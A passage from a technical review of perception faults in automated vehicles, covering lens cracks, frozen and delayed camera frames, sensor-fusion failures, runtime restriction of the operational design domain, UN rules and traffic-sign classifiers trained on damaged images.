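Simulated cracks affected truck detection about as much as real ones did, but they hurt pedestrian detection in BDD100K far more. In KITTI, one kind of crack raised the pedestrian score and the other lowered it. These results only partly support Prabhakar and colleagues' conclusion that simulated and real cracks have similar effects. The experiment also can't show which detector handles cracks best, because each was run on a different dataset.

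### Do cracked images look like clean ones?

The study also compares whole sets of images using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution P differs from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

The measure is zero for identical sets of images. For reference, Prabhakar and colleagues compared KITTI's street scenes with pictures of cats, which gave 2.434. Simulated and real crack patterns differed by only 0.36, and the values were similar after the researchers laid the patterns over KITTI images. In their abstract, they infer that the cracks "do not introduce significant distributional shifts".

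If so, a detector of unfamiliar images would have trouble detecting cracks that make the perception network fail. But the comparisons don't support the inference. They compare simulated cracks with real ones, clean recordings with clean KITTI images, and cracked recordings with cracked KITTI images. None of them clearly compares clean and cracked images of the same streets. (One pair has the same description on both sides, presumably a misprint.) The low values suggest that the simulated cracks resemble real ones, at least on a scale where cats are at the far end, but they provide little evidence about whether a cracked image resembles a clean one.

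### Adversarial without an adversary

Prabhakar and colleagues define an adversarial sample as an image that a model classifies correctly until someone or something adds an error to it. A crack can be such an error. They argue that physical attacks also work by covering part of the camera or the object, and that an input is adversarial because of its effect on the network's output. The network receives only the image, which doesn't show whether anyone intended the marks. The closest earlier work they name is *Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019), which misled classifiers with a carefully designed translucent sticker on the lens.

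There is also a theoretical case for treating adversarial images and randomly corrupted images together. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) present evidence that errors on both are forms of the same phenomenon. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) find it unclear why errors from small malicious changes should be a different kind of security problem from other errors.

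Random noise and an attacker can both cause errors by pushing an image across the same boundary, but the attacker can do it with a much smaller change. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a network errs on every image beyond a flat boundary at distance d from a clean image. Random noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If this happens 1% of the time, d is about 2.3σ. In an image with 150,000 pixel values, the total length of the noise is typically about 387σ, so an attacker who moves straight towards the boundary needs a change only about 1/166 as large.

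This is why the usual definitions include intent. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Ian Goodfellow defines adversarial examples as inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". An input counts even if the model makes no mistake on it, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%. The Michigan definition requires an error but not intent. By that definition, a cracked image that causes no error isn't adversarial, yet the paper calls all its cracked images adversarial.

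Other papers limit the term "adversarial" in a similar way to Goodfellow. *Anomalous Example Detection in Deep Learning* (2020) classes adversarial examples as intentional anomalies, and *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) describes them as the product of a deliberate search by an algorithm. *MagNet* (2017) excludes naturally occurring inputs because no classifier is perfect, so mistakes on them are ordinary test errors. Without such a limit, any image taken in fog or at dusk would count as adversarial if a network got it wrong.

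*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that scratches designed to mislead networks that estimate distance caused larger errors than random scratches within the same limits. A test with 10,000 random cracks therefore estimates how often accidental damage of that kind causes errors, but doesn't reveal the worst pattern somebody could design. An attacker can also change the pattern after developers improve the network.

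"Physics-based" is a useful description because such an input could plausibly occur on the road. "Adversarial" suggests a worst-case test, which the study did not include. A crack is better described as a sensor fault that causes a covariate shift and sometimes an error.

### One crack, many frames

As in the stop-sign example, an image that shows a crack is generally out of distribution under the first two meanings, because it differs from the training data and falls outside the specified domain. If the crack is faint, though, the image may still closely resemble the training data. A practical specification would limit the size and position of cracks, since one on the passenger's side may never enter the camera's view.

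Under the third meaning, beyond what the network handles correctly, whether an image is out-of-distribution can change from frame to frame. In the Michigan video, YOLOv8 missed the car and later detected it through the same crack. A monitor that predicts errors could therefore be right to accept one frame and reject the next, while a monitor that checks the camera should report the crack in every frame.

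A crack persists, so a monitor can combine weak evidence from many frames. Possenti and colleagues describe hardware faults as typically permanent or progressively worse, and *REVIVE* (Choudhry and Das, 2026) notes that physical vandalism can affect a camera until someone cleans or replaces it. Suppose a check flags 30% of frames with a crack and 5% of frames without one, which makes it too unreliable to judge a single frame. The monitor could examine 30 frames from different scenes and raise an alarm if the check flags at least six. If the results are independent, it detects the crack 92% of the time and raises a false alarm 0.3% of the time. Real frames are less independent, because low sun or rain can trigger the check many times in a row.

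A crack is also easier to detect because it stays on the same pixels while the street moves through the image as the car drives. Averaging many scenes blurs the street and leaves the crack visible. The scenes have to vary, because a vehicle ahead at a steady distance also stays in nearly the same place. For the same reason, a false object caused by a crack can look like a vehicle travelling at the car's own speed. Tracking software that accepts an object once it has appeared in several successive frames removes brief false positives, but it may accept this false object.

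The visibility of a permanent crack can vary. A study by He and colleagues found that a scratched cover had almost no effect on distance estimates at night when the headlights of the car in view were off. A monitor may therefore have to collect evidence over several trips and keep it while the monitored vehicle is parked.

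## Frozen, missing and late frames: software faults that leave the picture normal

A software fault can deliver a clear picture at the wrong time, or no picture at all. *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Hu, 2020), a study from General Motors, examines such faults alongside the neural network's errors. Hu found that earlier research dealt almost entirely with the network's errors. He added three faults that he had met while developing perception software: missing data, frozen data and timing faults.

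### Four faults and five measurements

Hu injected each fault into Faster R-CNN, the two-stage detector:

- *Network errors.* The network had trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a general photo collection, and Hu ran it on images from a test car without retraining it.
- *Missing data.* A communication error or a memory crash can leave part of the network without data. Hu replaced the data with zeros.
- *Frozen data.* The input image stops updating, usually because of a fault in the sensor or the connection. Hu copied the previous frame into the current one.
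- *Timing faults.* A memory leak, or programs that block each other, can slow the network down or stop it. Hu inserted a delay.

A diagnostic program runs alongside the detector and takes five measurements per frame. The first is the processing time, from the moment the image enters the network until the result comes out. The second is the spatial variance, which measures how much the values differ across the image and is zero for a uniformly black frame. The third is the temporal change between frame k and the one before it:

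Δₖ = mean of (dₖ − dₖ₋₁)²

Here d is the data at one layer of the network, or the image at the input. The last two measurements are error rates that compare the detected objects with a reference list of the objects actually present. Each object in the list gets a score, which is the overlap between its box and the best matching detection multiplied by a value for how well the classes agree (1 for a car detected as a car, 0.9 for a truck detected as a car). The false negative rate is 1 minus the average of these scores, and the false positive rate is the same calculation for the detections.

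The program checks the processing time first, then looks for missing data and then for frozen data. If it finds either, it skips the remaining checks because the data is invalid.

### Fifty frames

Hu tested the program on 50 frames from the car's front camera. He blanked frame 6, and its spatial variance fell to 0.000000008. He froze the input at frame 10, and the temporal change was zero from frame 11 to frame 30. In a separate run he delayed frame 10, which then took 1.38 seconds instead of the usual 0.49. The program identified all three faults correctly.

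It also flagged network errors. In frame 4, the network detected one of five visible objects, for a false negative rate of 0.85. In frame 35, it detected a potted plant that was not in the reference list and missed the traffic signs, so the false positive and false negative rates were both 1. PASCAL VOC has no class for traffic signs, so this is a semantic shift.

These results show that the measurements work in principle. The freeze test was almost certain to succeed because Hu copied a frame and then checked whether two frames were identical. He injected each software fault once, tuned the thresholds by hand on test samples, and reported no false alarm rate. The reference list came from hand-labelled data, but a car on the road would have to build one from maps, other sensors or other vehicles.

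The timing check can also miss late frames, because its clock starts when the image enters the network. A frame that is already a second old on arrival passes as long as the network processes it at normal speed.

### Why one picture is not enough

An OOD detector that scores single images can't detect a frozen frame, because the pixels don't show how old the picture is. The same pixels always get the same score, so if the detector in the stop-sign example accepted the picture taken 60 metres from the sign when it was fresh, it will accept it again two seconds later. The frozen picture could even be identical to a training image. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because the detector would then also reject the picture when it was fresh.

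Frozen pictures occur in cars on the road. In 2025, Ford recalled 1,075,299 vehicles in the United States over a software problem, according to CBS News (2025). In its recall notice, Ford warns that the rear-view image may be "frozen, missing, or delayed" when the car is reversing, and tells dealers to update the software. Ford knew of one minor crash and no injuries. The picture in these cars goes to a human driver, who can also look over a shoulder. A software fault of this kind can affect every car with the same version. For the 2024 Ranger, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V315* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, identifies the affected vehicles by versions 1.7 to 1.9 of Ford's SYNC4 software.

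### Checks on the data stream

The car industry already has standard checks for messages between a vehicle's computers. AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardises vehicle software, describes them in its *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024). The sender adds control data to each message and the receiver checks it. A checksum is a number calculated from the content, so the receiver's calculation gives a different result if the content changes on the way. A sequence counter goes up by one with every message, which reveals repeated or lost messages. A timeout raises an alarm if nothing arrives in the expected time. AUTOSAR warns that loss and delay may go undetected if the checks don't run periodically, since a check that runs only when a message arrives can't detect that none has arrived.

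These checks protect the message but don't show whether the picture in it is new. If the camera software freezes but keeps sending the old picture in new messages, the counter still goes up and the checksum is still correct.

Timestamps can also hide a fault, because a stamp added after the fault makes an old picture look new. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a mobile reconnaissance robot, warns in its section on timing that the time at which a frame becomes available in memory isn't necessarily the time of exposure. The stamp should therefore come from as close to the image sensor as possible and stay with the picture. The clocks of the camera and the main computer also need to agree, since an unnoticed offset of 300 milliseconds makes every calculated age wrong by that amount.

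Comparing successive frames can catch a freeze even when the counter and timestamp look normal. Noise in a working image sensor usually makes two frames differ slightly, even in a parked car, so an exact match suggests a freeze. But a test that requires an exact match can miss one. *A Novel No-reference Video Quality Metric for Evaluating Temporal Jerkiness* (2014), a study of video playback, recommends a small non-zero threshold because repeated frames can differ slightly after display and recapture. In a car, compressing the same picture twice could have a similar effect. Raising the threshold makes a freeze harder to tell from slow, smooth motion or from the nearly still view at a red light. The comparison also fails if the software replays a loop of several old frames.

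Another check compares the images with the vehicle's own motion. In the stop-sign example, the wheel sensors show that the car has travelled 28 metres in two seconds, so the sign should appear almost twice as large (60/32 ≈ 1.9), but its size in the frozen picture is unchanged. A constant delay is harder to detect this way. At a steady speed on a straight road, late frames change at the same rate as fresh ones. The delay shows only when the car brakes or turns, because the motion sensors register the change before the images do.

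The table assumes that the sender adds the counter and checksum just before transmission, and that the timestamp records the exposure.

| Fault | Counter | Timestamp or timeout | Checksum | Successive frames | Vehicle's motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frame arrives | When the next one arrives | Yes | No | No | No |
| Receiver reuses an old message | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | If the car is moving |
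| Camera sends an old picture in a new message | No | Yes | No | Yes | If the car is moving |
| Fresh pictures arrive late | No | Yes | No | No | If the car brakes or turns |
| Content changes in transit | No | No | Yes | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Camera swaps two colours | No | No | No | No | No |

If no frame arrives, an OOD detector has nothing to score. If the software substitutes a black frame, the detector may well flag it, but Hu's variance check is a simpler way to detect it. Losing one frame matters little at thirty frames a second, but if a sensor fails completely, the system must rely on the others.

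### Six metres behind

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second moves 20 × 0.3 = 6 metres in 300 milliseconds. If a frame that old shows a stop sign 46 metres ahead, the sign is now 40 metres ahead. The planner calculates that the vehicle must brake at 4.3 m/s² to stop at the sign, but it needs to brake at 5 m/s².

A constant delay causes an error proportional to speed, so the 6 metres shrink to zero as the car comes to a stop. If the software has the true exposure time, it can correct for the car's own movement by subtracting the 6 metres, but it would still have to predict how other road users have moved since the exposure.

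The maximum acceptable age depends on how soon the car has to be able to stop. *Zephyron* bases its braking calculation on the image age A, the delay T before the command takes effect, the minimum braking deceleration a, and a safety margin m. At speed v, a simple condition for stopping within distance d is:

v(A + T) + v²/(2a) + m ≤ d

The oldest acceptable picture is 0.3 seconds old for a car travelling at v = 20 m/s towards an obstacle d = 50 m away, if it brakes at a = 5 m/s² after a delay of T = 0.1 s and must stop with a margin of m = 2 m. *Zephyron* proposes marking results older than such a limit as stale and excluding them.

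The monitor also needs time to detect the fault. AUTOSAR uses the term "fault tolerant time interval" for the longest time a fault can be active before a hazard occurs. The car in the stop-sign example has to start braking within about two seconds of the freeze to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s². At thirty frames a second, the monitor receives about 60 copies of the picture in that time, so it can wait for several before raising an alarm. It could have much less time if a pedestrian stepped into the road.

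### Delays at a simulated junction

How much a delay matters depends on how the car uses the information. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) tested this by altering the vehicle positions that the perception system passes to the control software. They did not simulate a camera, so the cause of an error made no difference. They call these errors hallucinations and simulated six types: wrong distances, wrong angles, phantom vehicles, missed vehicles, blind regions and delays.

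The simulated car has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights. Five other cars approach from the side at up to 54 km/h and have the right of way. The control software predicts when a gap will open and adjusts the car's speed to reach it. The study covers 18,356 valid runs, 8,695 with the error program off and 9,661 with it on. To simulate a delay, the program holds back the position data for 20 or 40 cycles of about 14.5 milliseconds, then replays it in order.

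| Delay | Collision odds relative to the baseline | 95% confidence interval | Change in mean closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 s | 0.65 | 0.20–1.55 | −0.95 m |
| 0.58 s | 3.00 | 1.75–4.85 | −1.27 m |

The 0.58-second delay tripled the odds of a collision. The 0.29-second delay had no statistically significant effect, but the confidence interval is too wide to rule out harm. At full speed, a crossing car travels about 8.7 metres in 0.58 seconds and 4.4 metres in 0.29 seconds. The mean closest distance in the baseline runs was 8.62 metres, so the longer delay could use up most of the usual clearance. Missed vehicles raised the odds of a collision to 5.20 times the baseline, more than either delay did, but this ranking depends on the delays chosen. A two-second camera freeze is well outside the tested range.

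The closest distances are harder to interpret. In half of the error conditions, the program decided once at the start of each run whether the error would occur, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, only about 18% of these runs should have contained an error, yet the mean closest distance across all of them was 1.73 metres below the baseline. If the error-free runs matched the baseline, the runs with an error would have had to come 9.5 metres closer on average, which is more than the baseline distance of 8.62 metres. Something else must have differed between these runs and the baseline runs.

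The collision results are more plausible, because the odds of a collision did not rise significantly at error probabilities of 1% and 5% but reached 8.53 times the baseline at 50%. The figure of 3.00 probably understates the effect of an actual delay, since many runs counted as delayed contained none. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often the errors were active, and they caution that their figures apply only to this junction and its simplified control software.

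### Wrong units and wrong colours

A unit mismatch is another fault that can leave each input looking normal. In the York example, a temperature module works in Celsius but the system expects Fahrenheit. On a summer day, the module reports 30, which the system reads as 30 °F, or about −1 °C. The car may slow down for ice that can't be there. The camera image is unaffected, and 30 is an ordinary value on either scale. Over a year the fault becomes visible, because the readings never reach the 70s or 80s that a Fahrenheit thermometer would show in summer, so Hodge and colleagues can reasonably list it as a cause of covariate shift. A detector that checks one reading at a time may find nothing wrong, but comparing the reading with a second thermometer would reveal the error at once.

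Other software faults do change the picture. Suppose an update makes the image processor swap the red and blue values of every pixel. The stop sign turns blue, while the grey road and white lines look the same because their red and blue values are nearly equal. The frames still arrive on time, with correct counters and checksums, and they match the car's motion. An OOD detector that looks at single images has a good chance of catching this fault if the scene has enough colour. A wrong exposure setting may be harder to catch. If the software keeps its daylight setting in a tunnel, the pictures come out very dark, and a detector that has learned from night images might accept them.

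## Losing one sensor of several

Swapped colours and a wrong exposure setting matter less if the car also has a lidar, which supplies its own light and doesn't register colour. Many automated vehicles combine data from both sensors, a technique called sensor fusion. The camera is used to identify objects ahead, and the lidar to locate them precisely.

### How fusion hides or spreads a fault

In late fusion, separate networks process the image and the lidar's point cloud, and other software merges their results. Baidu's driving software, Apollo, works this way. Other networks merge the data earlier, converting both inputs into intermediate values on a common overhead map of the surroundings and then detecting objects on that map. Both designs require the position and direction of each sensor on the car.

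A sensor can stop sending data, send poor data, or send good data from the wrong position. Suppose dirt slowly covers the camera while the lidar keeps finding the cars ahead. The combined result stays good, so nobody may notice that the system now depends on one sensor. Safety engineers call this a latent fault, and it becomes dangerous when the lidar fails too.

A misaligned sensor can also make the software misuse data from a working one. If a bump turns the lidar by three degrees, the point cloud is as sharp as before, but the points from a pedestrian 20 metres away appear about a metre to one side. The software then matches those points with whatever the camera shows next to the pedestrian.

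This fault is hard for an OOD detector to catch. A road scanned at a slight angle produces an ordinary point cloud, and the camera image is ordinary too. Only the combination differs from the training data, so a detector that scores each sensor separately has almost nothing to detect.

### MSC-Bench

In *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how well fusion networks perform under sensor faults and bad weather. They altered recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset made with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar. Each alteration had three levels of severity. They tested six networks that detect objects in 3D and four that map the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car.

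| Alteration | Sensor | Mildest level | Most severe level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera crash | Camera | 2 cameras lost | 5 cameras lost |
| Lost frames | Camera | 33% of frames | 83% of frames |
| Fewer beams | Lidar | 8 beams lost | 20 beams lost |
| Crosstalk (interference between lidars) | Lidar | 3% | 12% |
| Incomplete echoes | Lidar | 75% of affected readings lost | 95% of affected readings lost |
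| Spatial misalignment | Both | 1°, with 20% probability | 3°, with 60% probability |
| Temporal misalignment | Both | Frozen frame, with 20% probability | Frozen frame, with 60% probability |
| Fog | Both | 300 m visibility | 50 m visibility |
| Snow | Both | 5 mm/h | 70 mm/h |

Motion blur and six combinations of a camera failure with a lidar failure bring the total to 16. For each one, Liu and colleagues calculated a resilience score:

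RS = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃) / (3 · A₀)

Here A₁ to A₃ are the network's accuracy scores at the three levels, and A₀ is its score on clean data. A network unaffected by a fault scores 100%.

Averaged over all 16 alterations, the object detectors kept between 55% and 67% of their clean score, and the mapping networks kept between 50% and 56%. The best network on clean data was not the most resilient in either group. Among the mapping networks, HIMap had the highest clean score and the lowest resilience. A developer who picks a network by its clean score could therefore choose one that tolerates faults badly.

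Losing cameras or camera frames had little effect on object detection, probably because the lidar still supplied the positions. Incomplete lidar echoes alone also did little harm. But when Liu and colleagues combined incomplete echoes with either camera failure, performance fell substantially. Defects in a single camera can also be tolerable until they are combined.

Reducing the number of lidar beams hurt performance much more than incomplete echoes did. Liu and colleagues included the reduction to represent a different lidar model rather than a defect. A working lidar can therefore produce data that is out of distribution for a network trained on data from another lidar model, and an ageing lidar that loses beams may produce similar data.

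The mapping networks performed worst in snow, which hides the road surface and weakens the lidar's reflections. Their mean average precision fell from 62–75% to 19–24%.

For frozen frames and fog, the object detectors' performance was stable at the first two levels and dropped sharply at the third. A limit on valid input for fog would therefore lie between 150 and 50 metres of visibility, but three levels are too few to place it more exactly. The benchmark also never removes the lidar completely, although these networks seem to depend on it most.

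### Twenty-four faults in Apollo

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults into the Apollo driving system in a simulator. The faults include both damage to the sensors and outside causes such as rain and glare.

For each fault, the researchers generated 100 traffic scenarios and first ran them with healthy sensors. They used a scenario only if Apollo handled it safely, so they could attribute later failures to the fault. Ceccarelli and Secci's simulated car, by contrast, sometimes crashed even with clean images.

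A search program then looked for harmful versions of each fault, for example by changing the angle of the lidar. It started with random versions, kept those that brought the car closest to a collision or furthest from its normal path, and combined and altered them to make new ones. Apollo failed a scenario if more than five versions of the fault caused a safety violation. Violations included colliding, obstructing other road users, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination.

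The table gives a selection of the results, as the average number of scenarios with violations over ten repetitions.

| Camera fault | Scenarios | Lidar fault | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Wrong angle | 95.0 |
| Colour noise from the image processor | 33.3 | Wrong position | 90.6 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Covered lens | 25.8 | Rain, snow or mud | 85.8 |
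| Blur | 25.0 | Crosstalk | 78.6 |
| Shifted white balance | 9.4 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Dust | 1.8 | Lost beams | 60.8 |
| Wrong angle or position | 0.6 each | Noise from internal circuits | 51.0 |

The search found harmful lidar angles in 95 of 100 scenarios, but this does not mean that a bumped lidar causes a violation 95% of the time. When the researchers chose the fault settings at random instead, they found significantly fewer violations.

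A misaligned camera had little effect, while a misaligned lidar was the worst fault in the study. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo takes distances directly from the lidar point cloud and uses the camera mainly to classify objects. Its fusion software can therefore use lidar data to correct a misaligned camera, but it has no equally good way to correct a misaligned lidar. A system that relied more on cameras might show the opposite pattern.

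Fusion also can't replace information that only one sensor provides. Lidar can measure where a traffic light is but not its colour. When the camera's white balance was reddish, Apollo classified a green light as red and stopped. A yellowish white balance caused it to classify a yellow light as green and drive on.

Tian and colleagues conclude that Apollo tolerates an ageing lidar to some extent, because such a system can gradually shift its trust to other sensors. This is a conjecture, since the experiment injected the full loss of beams at once instead of simulating a slow decline. The lost beams still caused violations in 61 scenarios.

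The researchers also tested five kinds of fault on a real car with one lidar and one camera. They covered part of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned or moved the lidar, and aimed a powerful torch at both sensors. They used cardboard boxes to represent other road users. For each kind of fault, they repeated ten cases in which the simulated car had failed, and did this five times, selecting new cases each time. The real car failed in 60% of the cases with a covered lens, 82% of those with a turned lidar and 92% of those with strong light. These figures are evidence that the simulation is realistic, but they don't estimate how dangerous each fault is, because the researchers selected only cases that had failed in simulation.

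### When sensors disagree

A second sensor also lets the car check the first. If the lidar finds an obstacle 32 metres ahead and the camera puts it at 60 metres, at least one of them is wrong, even if both inputs look normal. This comparison would expose the frozen frame in the stop-sign example. Tesla removed radar from its cars, leaving a camera-only system that can't make this kind of comparison.

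Sensors can disagree even when none of them is faulty. A camera may detect a person on an advertising poster where the lidar detects a flat panel, or a lorry may block one sensor's view but not the other's. To find faults, a monitor has to look for disagreements that persist or follow a pattern. For example, a lidar rotated out of alignment shifts every object by the same angle in every frame.

Disagreement between two sensors also isn't enough to tell which one is wrong, but the car's own motion can help. When the car drives straight ahead, parked cars and buildings should move straight backwards in the lidar point cloud. If they move at an angle of three degrees instead, the lidar is probably misaligned.

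With three sensors, the system can take a majority vote, but the majority may be wrong. In dense fog, the camera and lidar might both miss a stationary truck that the radar detects, and the system would then reject the only correct measurement. It could instead brake whenever any one sensor detects an obstacle, but then any false echo from a metal sign could stop the car. If the system knows which sensors are working better, giving those sensors more weight would be a better approach.

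The comparison fails completely if all the sensors produce the same error. This is why strong light is so difficult for Apollo. It overexposes the camera and saturates the lidar, so neither can supply the data missing from the other.

Suppose the camera and lidar each miss an obstacle 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, both miss it 0.01% of the time. If glare also blinds both sensors 0.1% of the time, the combined rate rises to about 0.11%, eleven times as high. Most of the joint misses then come from glare, and comparing the sensors doesn't reveal them because the outputs agree. A separate check could detect the glare, because an overexposed image is easy to recognise.

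### Shrinking the domain

Once a car detects a fault, it has to determine whether it can continue. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* notes that data cleaning, recalibration and similar remedies don't solve the complete failure of a sensor, so the car has to rely on its other sensors. But those may not support everything the car could do before.

*An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) proposed restricting the operational design domain while the car drives. It calls the part that remains the restricted operational domain. Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, also describes a working implementation.

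In the design summarised in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020), health monitors check the parts of the system and report to a manager program, which works out the current restrictions. A second program checks whether the car is within those restrictions. A supervisor then selects the mode of operation, which may be an emergency manoeuvre.

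This idea makes it possible to write the valid input domain as a function of the health of the sensors. Let h be the state of all the sensors, such as "camera working, lidar range halved", and let R(h) be the part of the ODD in which the developers claim that the car is safe in that state. The valid input domain is then

V(h) = {(w, x) : w ∈ R(h) and x ∈ X(w, h)}

Here w is a set of road conditions, including the car's speed, and X(w, h) is the sensor data x that the developers expect from sensors in state h under those conditions. With healthy sensors, R(h) is the whole ODD. As a fault gets worse, R(h) shrinks. When the car can no longer drive safely anywhere, R(h) and V(h) are empty.

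Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, recount an example from Colwell and colleagues in which a sensor failure shortens the car's detection range. The permitted speed follows from the same stopping condition as for late frames, here without the image age and the safety margin. With reaction time T, braking deceleration a and detection range d, it is

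vT + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for the highest permitted speed gives

v = −aT + √(a²T² + 2ad)

With T = 1 s and a = 5 m/s², a range of 100 metres allows a speed of up to −5 + √1025 ≈ 27.0 m/s, or about 97 km/h.

| Detection range | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 97 km/h |
| 50 m | 64 km/h |
| 25 m | 42 km/h |
| 10 m | 22 km/h |

Halving the range from 100 to 50 metres reduces the permitted speed by only a third, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The car can often continue, but not on every road. At 42 km/h it may be fine in a city but would obstruct the traffic behind it on a motorway. A wet road reduces the permitted speed further. If it limits braking to 3 m/s², a range of 50 metres permits only about 52 km/h.

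The formula assumes a stationary obstacle, and it helps only if the monitor has the correct sensor range. Suppose the range falls to 50 metres but the monitor still uses 100. The car continues at 97 km/h, detects a stationary truck at 50 metres, travels 27 metres before it brakes, and hits the truck at about 80 km/h. Even when the monitor detects the fault at once, the car needs time to slow down. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² from 97 to 64 km/h takes about 4.6 seconds, during which the car is outside its restricted domain.

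The car can restrict its manoeuvres as well as its speed. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a monitor that reports the quality of the vehicle's remaining capabilities, so that the vehicle performs only the manoeuvres those capabilities support. For instance, a car that has lost its left rear sensor might stay in its lane but stop changing lanes to the left.

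Stopping at every fault would be simpler, but it has its own risks. Brettin and colleagues studied remotely driven vehicles, and several of them had found in earlier simulations that braking in a straight line on a city street can be unsafe if another vehicle is following. They also argue that a manoeuvre shouldn't be called "minimal risk" if the vehicle ignores its surroundings. A car therefore needs working sensors even to stop safely, and has to start the manoeuvre before it loses them. For remotely driven vehicles, they still prefer to use a dedicated system to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition as soon as something malfunctions.

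### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 function for motorways. Its original version, which took effect in January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h and required a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. With the reaction time and braking assumed above, 46 metres would permit 61 km/h. Amendments adopted in 2022 allow speeds up to 130 km/h.

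The regulation requires the system to check itself for failures and confirm its performance at all times. One example in the regulation is confirming that the system has detected at least one object at or beyond its declared range since the start of the trip. This directly tests d in the formula, although one detection early in a trip doesn't rule out dirt or ice later on. The manufacturer also needs a strategy, such as lowering the speed or asking the driver to take over, for conditions that shorten the detection range.

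On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted broader rules for fully automated driving systems. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum passed identical rules under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries accept each other's vehicle approvals. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for this. The version for the 1998 agreement is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The final draft for the 1958 agreement is numbered 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

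A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to the Korea Herald, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives roughly one month after adoption. January is more plausible for the 1958 agreement because it gives countries six months to object to a new regulation.

WAM's summary lists general duties rather than a specific sensor check like the one in Regulation 157. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles' performance on the road, and show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. A manufacturer would find that hard to show for a car that kept driving at 97 km/h with a detection range of 50 metres.

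## Training a traffic-sign classifier on failed images

A car with a damaged camera needs fewer restrictions if its networks can still interpret the images. Researchers at the University of Florence tested two ways to do this for traffic signs. In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) trained networks on clean images and combined their predictions for several images of the same sign. In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) added simulated camera failures to the training images.

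Both studies used the same three public collections of sign photographs: GTSRB from Germany, BelgiumTSC from Belgium and DITS from Italy. The networks only had to classify a sign, without first finding it in a street scene. The researchers merged the original labels into nine groups based on shape, colour and content, such as blue rectangular signs. Sorting signs into these groups is easier than telling one speed limit from another.

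The researchers tested AlexNet, a milestone network from 2012, and the newer InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2. They took versions already trained on ImageNet, a large general photo collection, and retrained them on traffic signs. They simulated 13 types of failure from Ceccarelli and Secci's catalogue in 103 configurations, including 36 for dirt and 15 for broken lenses.

The simulation applies each failure to the photograph of the sign. On a real car, dirt is spread across the whole camera image and the sign takes up only a small part of it, so the same dirt might miss the sign or cover it completely.

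### Three pictures of one sign

On clean images, the best single network in the 2022 study correctly classified 99.4% of the German signs, 99.7% of the Belgian signs and 96.0% of the Italian signs. To improve accuracy, the researchers trained a second-level classifier that uses the first network's probabilities for three pictures of the same sign to give a final answer. This method reached 100% accuracy on all three clean collections.

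The classifier was less reliable on failed images. The table gives the largest loss of accuracy for each failure, in percentage points, using the best network for that failure.

| Failure | German signs, one picture | German signs, three pictures | Belgian signs, one picture | Belgian signs, three pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Ice | 26.5 | 2.4 | 39.4 | 37.5 |
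| Wrong brightness | 40.2 | 6.9 | 67.3 | 62.0 |
| Broken lens | 52.5 | 11.2 | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| Noise | 57.4 | 37.7 | 77.0 | 77.3 |

Under the worst noise, accuracy on the Belgian signs was 22.75% with either method, so the two extra pictures did not help. The German pictures come from successive moments as a car approaches a sign, whereas the Belgian ones come from several cameras at the same moment. The simulation applied the same failure to all the pictures, which for the Belgian signs means every camera failed in the same way at once. The Belgian results may therefore understate how much a second, healthy camera would help.

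Atif and colleagues also combined two or three different networks. This usually raised accuracy but sometimes did worse than a single network. They concluded that no method was best for every failure, and proposed training on failed images and building a detector that raises an alarm about them as next steps.

### Adding the failures to the training set

For the 2023 study, the researchers made 103 damaged copies of every photograph and split each collection into training and test images. They trained two versions of each network. They trained the regular version on clean images with small changes of scale and position, which are commonly used to add variety, and the augmented version on the clean images and the damaged copies.

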